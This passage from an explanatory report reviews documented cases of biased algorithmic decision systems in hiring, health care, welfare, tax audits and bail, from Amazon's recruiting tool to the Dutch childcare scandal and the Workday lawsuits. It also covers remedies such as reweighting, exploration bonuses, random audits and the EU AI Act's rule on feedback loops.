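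An employer can't easily split its budget between separate campaigns, because Meta's rules against targeting job ads by gender would block them, as they did for Lambrecht and Tucker. Meta would have to split the money for the employer, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS. It already divides advertisers' budgets automatically for commercial purposes, so Imana and colleagues don't expect the change to need much engineering.

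## Case records from hiring, health care and public benefits

The findings against Meta began with ads that outsiders designed and paid for. Most other known cases came to light through leaks, official inquiries and lawsuits, or because an organization let researchers see its records. These cases concern jobs, medical care and family income, where a wrong decision can do far more harm than a missed ad. Hardly any include measurements over time, so claims about feedback loops usually rest on a system's design rather than on observation.

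### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars, five people familiar with the project told Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The team trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs favored men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralized those terms but couldn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate based on other terms, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

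People usually cite Amazon as a company whose software learned from its past hires. That is probably right, although Reuters did not say exactly what the models learned to predict. If they predicted whether Amazon hired an applicant, a shortage of women can't by itself explain why they penalized the word "women's". The word would not have helped predict who got the job if Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate. If the models instead scored how closely a résumé resembled earlier ones, the mostly male applicant pool would have been enough to produce the penalty.

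Nobody has identified an applicant who lost a job because of Amazon's recruiting tool. Reuters' sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The models also often recommended unqualified people, so bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped the project. There is no sign of a feedback loop. The evidence is thin, and no outsider has examined the models.

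### Spending as a measure of illness

The evidence is much better for a case in American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many choose patients using software that predicts medical spending. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted spending about equally well for both groups.

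But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so the spending records, though accurate, were a poor proxy for illness. To explain the gap in spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors.

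The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. They calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Changing the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict, had a smaller effect. In new models trained on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted spending and 27% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and spending. In a national dataset, it reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

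Black patients who needed extra care were harmed because they were less likely to be offered it, although the study didn't track their later health. The study also didn't test for a feedback loop, and it's hard to predict whether one would raise or lower patients' scores. Patients in the program see their doctors more often, which could raise their recorded spending and their next score. But the program also aims to prevent expensive emergencies, and preventing them would lower both.

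### Faces missing from the data

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product was wrong about more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but all three did far worse on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing*, after the companies had seen the first results:

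| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% on the same group. The difference suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, although the three companies in the first audit may also have tuned their products to pictures like those in the test.

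Unrepresentative training data is the likely cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru had to infer this because they couldn't see what the companies had trained on. They found that two standard collections of faces were about 80% and 86% light-skinned. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found further support in 2019, when it tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Most falsely matched East Asian faces more often than white ones, but several algorithms developed in China did not.

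Face recognition decides whether two pictures show the same person, so its error rates can't be added to the table above. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering guesses about gender, and independent testers have concentrated on recognition. NIST found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others, though the gaps were much smaller in some of the most accurate systems. Large gaps have persisted in software that people use, including the software with which British police searched their national database. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested that software, and the results became public in December 2025. At one setting, it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

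*Gender Shades* measured errors in a test, not harm to anyone, and neither audit bears on feedback loops, because the researchers tested finished software.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 to 2020 the tax administration's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications to check. The model, described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), gave each application a score between 0 and 1. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for the scores.

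A review could ruin parents financially because the office applied the law in a way that often led it to reclaim the entire allowance over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. A family that had received €12,000 and paid €200 too little of its own contribution could owe all of it back. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the office refused payment plans to those it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

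One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. To decide on the allowance, the office needed to know whether an applicant lived in the country lawfully, but it could establish this without scoring people by nationality. The authority also found that the office had used nationality to look for organized fraud and had unnecessarily kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. The office removed nationality from the model in October 2018, and the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

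Officials supplied the characteristic themselves, unlike in the cases where a model learned a proxy. They could have left it out, but that might not have been enough, since Amnesty also objects that other indicators, such as low income, can correlate with ethnic background.

Amnesty calls the model self-learning because it adjusted its weights using earlier examples of correct and incorrect applications. Whether this would create a feedback loop depends on how the office treated applications that nobody had checked. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. The office checks 100 of the Dutch parents and 300 of the others, and finds 10 and 30 mistakes. If it then counts unchecked applications as correct in the training data, the recorded error rates are 1% and 3%, and the model learns a difference caused by unequal checking. If it trains the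 model only on checked applications, both rates are 10%, and this loop does not form. Amnesty's warning of a loop that would reinforce discrimination is plausible, but none of the official inquiries measured one.

The Dutch parliament's inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the benefits office. The government resigned the following month, and the Dutch state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

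That number doesn't measure how many people the model harmed. In one of the central episodes, in 2014, officials stopped the allowances of about 300 families whom fraud investigators, not the model, had chosen. The families all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, and many were of Turkish descent. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the office had checked parents with foreign backgrounds more often than others, which was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The finding covered the office's methods as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish the model's effect from that of the staff or the harsh repayment rule.

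### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a similar model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. Much more is known about this model than about the one in the childcare scandal, but much less about the victims in Rotterdam.

| | Childcare allowance | Rotterdam welfare |
|---|---|---|
| In use | 2013–2020 | 2017–2021 |
| Training data | Past applications, correct and incorrect | 12,707 past investigations |
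| Nationality | An indicator until October 2018 | Not an indicator, but skill in Dutch was |
| Main evidence | Official inquiries | The model and its training data |
| Known harm | Severe, but only partly due to the model | No count of people wrongly investigated |

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained Rotterdam's model through freedom of information requests, and the city accidentally released the training data with it. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), they changed one fact at a time about invented recipients and recorded how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised it. The model used 315 pieces of information, including some from caseworkers' subjective impressions. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had warned in 2021 that the language variables could lead to biased outcomes, and the city suspended the model that year.

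Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated. This avoided treating unchecked recipients as honest, but the data could still be biased by how people were chosen for investigation. If caseworkers investigated fluent Dutch speakers at random and immigrants only after a tip, immigrants would have a higher recorded rate of violations even if the true rates were equal. A feedback loop was plausible if the model's choices entered later training data, but the journalists had only one version of the model and could not check whether this happened. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model for the same purpose.

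### Job applicants against Workday

Courts have not yet decided whether anyone suffered discrimination in the American cases over hiring and layoffs. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). He and three other plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people by race, sex, age and disability. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting.

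The disability claim concerns proxies. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of gaps in an employment history, which may come from illness. Workday replies that the claims are false, that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. An unbroken work history can look like a job qualification and still be a proxy for health, so the two sides may be describing the same criterion in different ways.

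Judge Rita Lin has let most of the case continue:

- In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. She reasoned, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports, that shared evidence could show whether the system disadvantages applicants over 40.
- In 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken Workday's side on this question. In a decision reported on July 6, she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
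- On June 22, 2026 she held that California's discrimination law can cover what Workday does at its headquarters there, even if the applicant lives elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed the disability claim but dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim, because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

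The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two filings of November 10. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and configure the tools differently, and that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

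One of Workday's arguments relies on a rough natural experiment, in which applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because most job applications fail anyway. If a tool cut someone's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, the share of applications ending in rejection or silence would rise from 98% to 99%, and hardly any applicant could notice the difference.

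Better evidence exists, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data in order to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which it doesn't legally control. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs had subpoenaed third parties for the records, and some had told them to ask Workday. Workday did have to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools. None of these rulings establishes what data the tools learned from or whether those tools have formed a feedback loop.

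### Meta's layoffs

Twenty-six Meta employees sued in July 2026 over job cuts that affected about 10% of the company's workforce, or nearly 8,000 people. The Express Tribune's *Meta used AI to target workers with medical conditions for layoffs* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that AI tools helped score and rank employees for dismissal. The tools included a chatbot called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked messages and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. The plaintiffs say this disadvantaged people with disabilities and those who had taken medical or family leave. Meta says that people made the decisions, not AI.

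If the scores worked as alleged, the skew would come from what they measured. An employee who works at the usual pace but takes three months of leave produces a quarter less over the year. A score based on total output would penalize the leave, but dividing output by days worked would avoid this. There is no public evidence of which kind of score Meta used, or how much any score mattered. The case concerns one round of layoffs, and the reported complaint doesn't describe a feedback loop.

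The plaintiffs asked the court to pause their dismissals. At a hearing, the judge seemed unlikely to agree for most of them but said he would look more closely at four with work visas, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*. He then declined to block the layoffs, though he saw "serious questions" in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Free Press Journal's *'Cannot Stop Job Cuts'* reports that he could reconsider if more evidence of AI's role emerges. The employees' contracts require private, individual arbitration of the underlying dispute, so the public may never learn how the scores worked.

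### One tool, many employers

Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software. If many employers use the same screening tool, it can make the same mistake about an applicant at several of them.

Suppose each hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to ten employers. If the employers use ten different tools whose errors are unrelated, each qualified applicant is wrongly rejected once on average, and practically nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same tool and the same information, the total number of wrong rejections is the same, but 10% of qualified applicants are rejected by every employer and the other 90% by none.

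*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Employers repeatedly rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they were all using the same algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

The first large-scale evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random people in its database. On average, the model does not recommend 42% of the applicants for a position,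 and employers usually reject them.

Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who was ill or distracted while playing could have those results count in every application during that time. Many positions also share a model. Most models served only one company, but 42 served more than one. Someone who applied to two companies with the same model would get the same score from both.

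Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Because positions differ in selectivity, Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate. The observed rate exceeded this baseline for every number of applications.

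This shows that the rejections were linked, but not that they were mistakes. Tools that can recognize weak candidates will tend to reject the same people, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the economists had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead employers to agree. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much employers with separate tools would agree about real applicants.

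Applying more widely helps. The researchers had pymetrics test 939 past applicants on 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for every kind of job. When the simulation used only models that plausibly suited each applicant, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Applicants who are recommended must still get past a human recruiter.

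The same data show larger racial disparities in some positions than in the overall averages. Overall, Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Under the "four-fifths rule", American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. About 11% of individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. These gaps remained even though Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model.

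Such gaps can cancel out in an average if they run in opposite directions. If a tool recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs, the overall rates are equal, but the Black rate for finance jobs is only 0.67 times the white rate. Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Dunham that they had found roughly this pattern.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing a tool makes exclusion worse overall. If three people apply for two jobs, one goes without work whether or not the firms rank applicants in the same order. Rejection by one firm also doesn't always mean rejection by the next, since the runner-up for the first job becomes the favorite for the second. They argue that a shared tool mostly changes who goes without work, and that it might make discrimination easier to find. The pymetrics study supports that last point,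 because only a vendor with many clients could supply such records.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument is persuasive about the number of people without jobs. It is less reassuring for someone whom a shared tool wrongly ranks last, because that person won't be even the second choice of any employer that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection stronger, that a single tool tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates and learns little about the rest. Lenders face the same problem with selective labels, but here it affects a whole labor market.

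A shared hiring tool can exclude someone repeatedly without a feedback loop, but it could also start one in two ways, neither of which Bommasani and colleagues measured. They cite research showing that long unemployment makes interviews less likely, so early rejections could contribute to later ones. A loop could also form in the vendor's models if people hired on its recommendation became the "current employees" from whom the next model learns.

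### How common the harm is, and compared with what

These cases are not a random sample. Amazon's became public because insiders talked, and Rotterdam's training data became public because the city made a mistake. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, which a vendor with worse results might not have done. Systems that harm people unnoticed are missing from the record, and so are most of those that work well. Claims Journal reports, citing numerous surveys, that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there have been few lawsuits. That could mean that the harm is rare, or that applicants seldom know whether an AI tool rejected them.

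The 11% of positions in the pymetrics data is the closest figure to a rate. It covers one vendor's games in a period ending in 2022, and it may be too low because most applicants didn't state their race and the researchers had to exclude positions where too few did. A ratio below four-fifths is a reason to investigate an employer but doesn't prove that it broke the law.

It is even harder to tell what would have happened without the systems. Dutch officials targeted the families in Eindhoven without the model's help, and people made the past hiring decisions that Amazon's models may have learned from. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the experiment with invented applications, about 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. That is lower than the 11% in the software study, but the two studies covered different jobs and defined discrimination differently,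 so the gap doesn't mean that the software was worse than the recruiters. To find out, an employer would have to randomly assign similar applicants to the software or to human screeners and compare who got through.

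## Comparisons with human decisions and tests of remedies

Courts allow a better comparison between software and people than hiring does, because many judges decide similar cases and the records show what released defendants did next. Comparing software with people also matters when choosing a remedy, because an organization that switches off a biased system usually returns the decision to a person.

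### The case for a learned rule

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe the American justice system as inconsistent, often mistaken and unequal in its effects. Judges differ greatly in how they treat the same type of defendant, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day, so even biased software can be an improvement.

Human decisions can form feedback loops too. A manager who stops interviewing graduates of one college never finds out if he was wrong about them. In Komiyama and Noda's model, employers could permanently shut out a minority after an unlucky early hire, even without using software.

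A learned rule is easier to test than a person's judgment. Journalists could repeatedly change one fact about an invented welfare recipient and rerun Rotterdam's model. A caseworker who saw the same file twice would notice, and might not be able to explain either decision. Developers can also change a rule for everyone at once. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a manufacturer to change the outcome its health software was trained to predict, most of the racial disparity disappeared without anyone having to persuade thousands of doctors to change their habits.

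However, these advantages depend on outsiders being able to examine the system. The journalists had Rotterdam's training data because the city released it by accident, and a court has let Workday keep its bias tests secret. A rule that no outsider can examine may be harder to challenge than a recruiter's decision, because a lawyer can question the recruiter.

### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law at the time required judges to consider only the risk of the defendant failing to appear in court. The researchers used about 555,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to train and test a model that predicted this risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

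The researchers couldn't see whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date if released, just as a bank never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Their main solution relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and that some judges are stricter than others.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Stricter judges, who see similar defendants, release 80, and 14 of them miss court. The researchers let the model choose 10 more people to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judges released. They know whether each of the 90 missed court. If 7 of the 10 did, the model would jail as many people as the stricter judges, but only 11 of the 80 people released would miss court, compared with 14 under the stricter judges.

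This test only covers jailing more people. A model that replaced the judges would also release some people the judges had jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. Under that assumption, the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

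The assumption could be wrong, because judges see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's behavior in the courtroom or the relatives who came. The researchers varied the assumption and still found gains. One of their simplest results doesn't depend on the assumption. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

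The results by race are less favorable to the model than the paper's summary suggests. It reports that the gains are possible while reducing racial disparities, which is true, but only with an added constraint:

| Who chooses | Black share of people in jail | Hispanic share of people in jail | Change in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57.3% | 31.6% | – |
| Model, no constraint | 59.8% | 30.2% | −24.7% |
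| Model, same release rate for every group | 48.8% | 33.2% | −23.0% |

Without the constraint, the model would have slightly raised the Black share of the jail population. The constraint removed the disparity in release rates and reduced the improvement by less than two percentage points. That reduction is small, and nobody could have calculated the same tradeoff for the judges. But the constraint requires a different cutoff for each racial group, so two defendants with the same predicted risk could get different decisions because of their race. In the United States, this raises the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact that Cofone describes.

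Critics also object that judges may have other aims, such as preventing violence. Kleinberg and colleagues found that rearrests fell in every category of crime, including violent crime. However, missed court dates are a safer measure because rearrests depend on where police patrol. Even so, some defendants miss court because they can't get time off work or find childcare, and a model can't distinguish them from defendants who fled.

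The study covers only one round of decisions. If a city let the model decide every case, it would lose the differences between judges that made the test possible, and the next version of the model would learn only from people the previous version had released.

### When judges keep the final say

In practice, courts usually give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. Albright studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score and recommended release without cash bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Such a disparity can arise even if the scores are fair, and a simulation in which judges always follow the scores would not show it.

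A randomized trial can measure the combined effect of the score and the judge. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for analyzing such trials without guessing how detained people would have behaved. Suppose a judge sees a risk score in a random half of 2,000 cases. The figures might be:

| | Without the score | With the score |
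|---|---|---|
| Defendants given cash bail | 300 | 320 |
| Released without bail | 700 | 680 |
| Of those released, number who break the conditions | 100 | 95 |

Because the cases that came with a score were chosen at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would break the conditions if released. Five fewer people broke them in the second half, so the judge must have ordered bail for five more of the people who would have. The other 15 extra bail orders went to people who would have kept the conditions. These numbers can be worked out without identifying the individual defendants.

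Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested a scoring tool that courts use. The scores did not measurably improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following the scores alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. These results are only limited evidence against learned rules in general, because the Wisconsin tool adds up points for a short list of facts, whereas the New York model learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases.

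### A bonus for uncertain candidates

Neither bail study solves the data problem, because the decision-maker still learns only about the people it releases. The remedy in the lending models was exploration, which means choosing some people in order to learn about them. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Li, Raymond and Bergman, tested this remedy on applications for professional jobs at a large American company.

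An ordinary screening model ranks applicants by how likely they seem to succeed. Li and colleagues' algorithm adds what MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus", which is larger when the firm has little data on people like the applicant. This may be because the applicant has an unusual degree or work history, or comes from a group the firm has seldom interviewed.

Suppose the firm has interviewed 1,000 people with a common background and hired 100 of them, or 10%. It has interviewed 20 people with a rare background and hired one, or 5%. The ordinary model always ranks the common background higher. The standard error is about 1 percentage point for the large group and 5 for the small one. If the bonus is twice the standard error, the common background scores about 12 and the rare one about 15, so the firm interviews more people with the rare background.

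If the firm interviews 80 more applicants from the group and hires 12, the group's hiring rate rises to 13%, and even the ordinary model would now choose them. If it hires only 4, the rate stays at 5%, the bonus shrinks, and the score drops to about 9. The firm then goes back to interviewing applicants with the common background.

Li and colleagues compared this algorithm with the firm's recruiters and with two models that only exploited past data, one of which also updated itself. These are the shares of applicants chosen for interview in the 2020 version of the paper:

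| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 10% | 35% |
| Exploit-only model, never updated | 2% | 41% |
| Exploit-only model, updated | 5% | 50% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 23% | 39% |

All three models chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, by similar margins. Updating alone barely helped Black and Hispanic applicants, as the lending models would predict.

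The bonus rewards uncertainty, though, so it only helps a group whose members are unfamiliar to the firm. The model with the bonus selected fewer women than either exploit-only model. Li and colleagues explain that the men in the data varied more in other ways, such as education and location, and so earned larger bonuses on average. An employer can't assume that exploration will correct a particular disparity.

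The experiment was a simulation using past applications. The researchers had hiring outcomes only for applicants the firm had interviewed, and estimated the rest partly from differences between strict and lenient screeners, much as in the bail study. They also measured quality by whether the firm hired the applicant. If the firm's interviewers were prejudiced, this label would reflect their prejudice, and the algorithm would learn it more efficiently. The main version of the algorithm could also use race and gender as inputs, which might expose an American employer to a claim of disparate treatment.

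An extension of the study simulated changes in applicants' potential over time, and the exploring algorithm learned about these changes more effectively. Without exploration, an old record of poor results can exclude a group long after the record has stopped being accurate.

Hiring is a better place to explore than lending or bail, because a wrong guess costs the firm only an interview.

### Random tax audits

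An organization can also collect a separate sample without using its usual selection rule. The US Internal Revenue Service does this by auditing a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much tax people underreport. These audits include returns that looked ordinary, so they reveal underreporting that the agency's normal audits miss.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race or use it to choose audits. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, the researchers had access to more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014.

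The researchers found this disparity in ordinary audits, not random ones, by estimating each taxpayer's race from their name and neighborhood. The range reflects two ways of using those estimates. One counts a person with a 70% chance of being Black as 70% of a Black taxpayer, which mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap. The other fits a line showing how the audit rate changes with the estimated chance of being Black, then compares the rates at 0% and 100%. It can overstate the gap if people of other races with similar names or neighbors also face more audits.

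The random audits helped to explain the disparity. A higher audit rate might be justified if Black taxpayers underreported more, but ordinary audits can't show whether they did, because those audits cover only returns the IRS already suspected. The random sample let Elzayn and colleagues test different selection rules on people whose true errors they knew. They focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers and an important source of the disparity. A rule that found the most underreported tax would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants.

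Other goals did raise their rate, such as minimizing the share of audits that find nothing wrong. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 40% chance of a $10,000 error. An agency that wants few fruitless audits would choose the first, even though the second brings in $4,000 on average instead of $900. The disparity also grew when the rule targeted only wrongly paid credits instead of all underreported tax, or when it limited audits of more complex returns. The disparity came largely from the choice of what to predict, as it did with the hospital software that predicted spending.

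The agency had reasons for those goals. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that IRS staff can close an average EITC audit in five hours, far less time than an audit of a rich person's return takes. An agency with too few skilled auditors may choose the simpler cases even if they recover less money. The rate of improper EITC payments also rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, although many of these payments resulted from honest mistakes about complicated rules.

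In 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, acknowledged the disparity and told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce its mail audits of claims for the credit and some similar benefits. He also announced changes to how it selects returns for those audits. Reducing the number of audits would mean that fewer Black taxpayers faced one, but the ratio of audit rates between Black and other claimants could stay the same if the selection rule did not change. Only a new measurement could show whether the changes to selection reduced the disparity. The Treasury's collaboration with the researchers followed a 2021 order on racial equity by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

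Elzayn and colleagues did not test for a feedback loop, but random audits would protect against one because the agency's suspicions don't affect who is selected. The Dutch benefits office could have used a similar sample to check whether parents without Dutch nationality made more mistakes than other parents. The drawback is that taxpayers who did nothing wrong still have to produce the paperwork.

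### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to adjust the model itself. Its system, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for closer review, a task similar to that of Rotterdam's model. According to an account from the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city wanted to protect vulnerable people more than it wanted to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

Smart Check's designers avoided several known mistakes. The system used 15 pieces of information, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, compared with 315 in Rotterdam. It left out nationality and gender, and its type of model let staff see how much each fact contributed to a score. An employee then reviewed every flagged application.

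Amsterdam also tested for bias, which was unusual. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what journalists learned when they asked other authorities about their checks. Rotterdam had never run code to see whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

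Smart Check was trained on past investigations. In its first test, it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. In response, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more and others less.

The standard form of this method weights each record so that both groups have the same rate of problems as the data overall. Suppose investigators found problems with 240 of 400 migrants (60%) and 240 of 600 other people (40%), which is 48% overall. Each migrant with a problem then counts as 0.8 of a case and each migrant without one as 1.3. Among the others, the weights are 1.2 and 0.87. The weights remove the link between migrant background and the label in the training data without changing any individual record.

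Reweighting appeared to work in testing, and Amsterdam began a pilot with real applications in 2023. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that the early results had vindicated the approach, according to a feature republished by the Pulitzer Center. But the bias changed direction in the pilot, where Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also did little better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city scrapped it, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025).

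One possible cause is overcorrection. The weights in the example treat the whole gap between 60% and 40% as bias. If half the gap reflects real differences in how often people make mistakes on the form, the reweighted model will predict too few errors for migrants and too many for everyone else. Real applicants may also have differed from the people in the old investigations. Correcting for one characteristic also doesn't protect another, so a correction for migration background could easily change the results for women.

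Chance may have contributed too. If 500 women and 500 men had filed error-free applications, and Smart Check had wrongly flagged 35% of the women and 30% of the men, the margin of error on that 5-point gap would be about 6 points. A city running a short pilot has to make its decision using figures with roughly this much uncertainty.

Amsterdam's decision to stop the pilot was reasonable because the software offered too little benefit to justify the risk. But stopping it didn't make the process fair, since caseworkers still chose whom to investigate and the pilot produced no evidence that they were unbiased. The city could have learned more by also investigating a small random sample of applications, which would have provided the same independent test of both the model and the caseworkers.

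### The European rule on feedback loops

These remedies were mostly voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will require some companies to address feedback loops. The third subparagraph of Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after a company has put them on the market or into service. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

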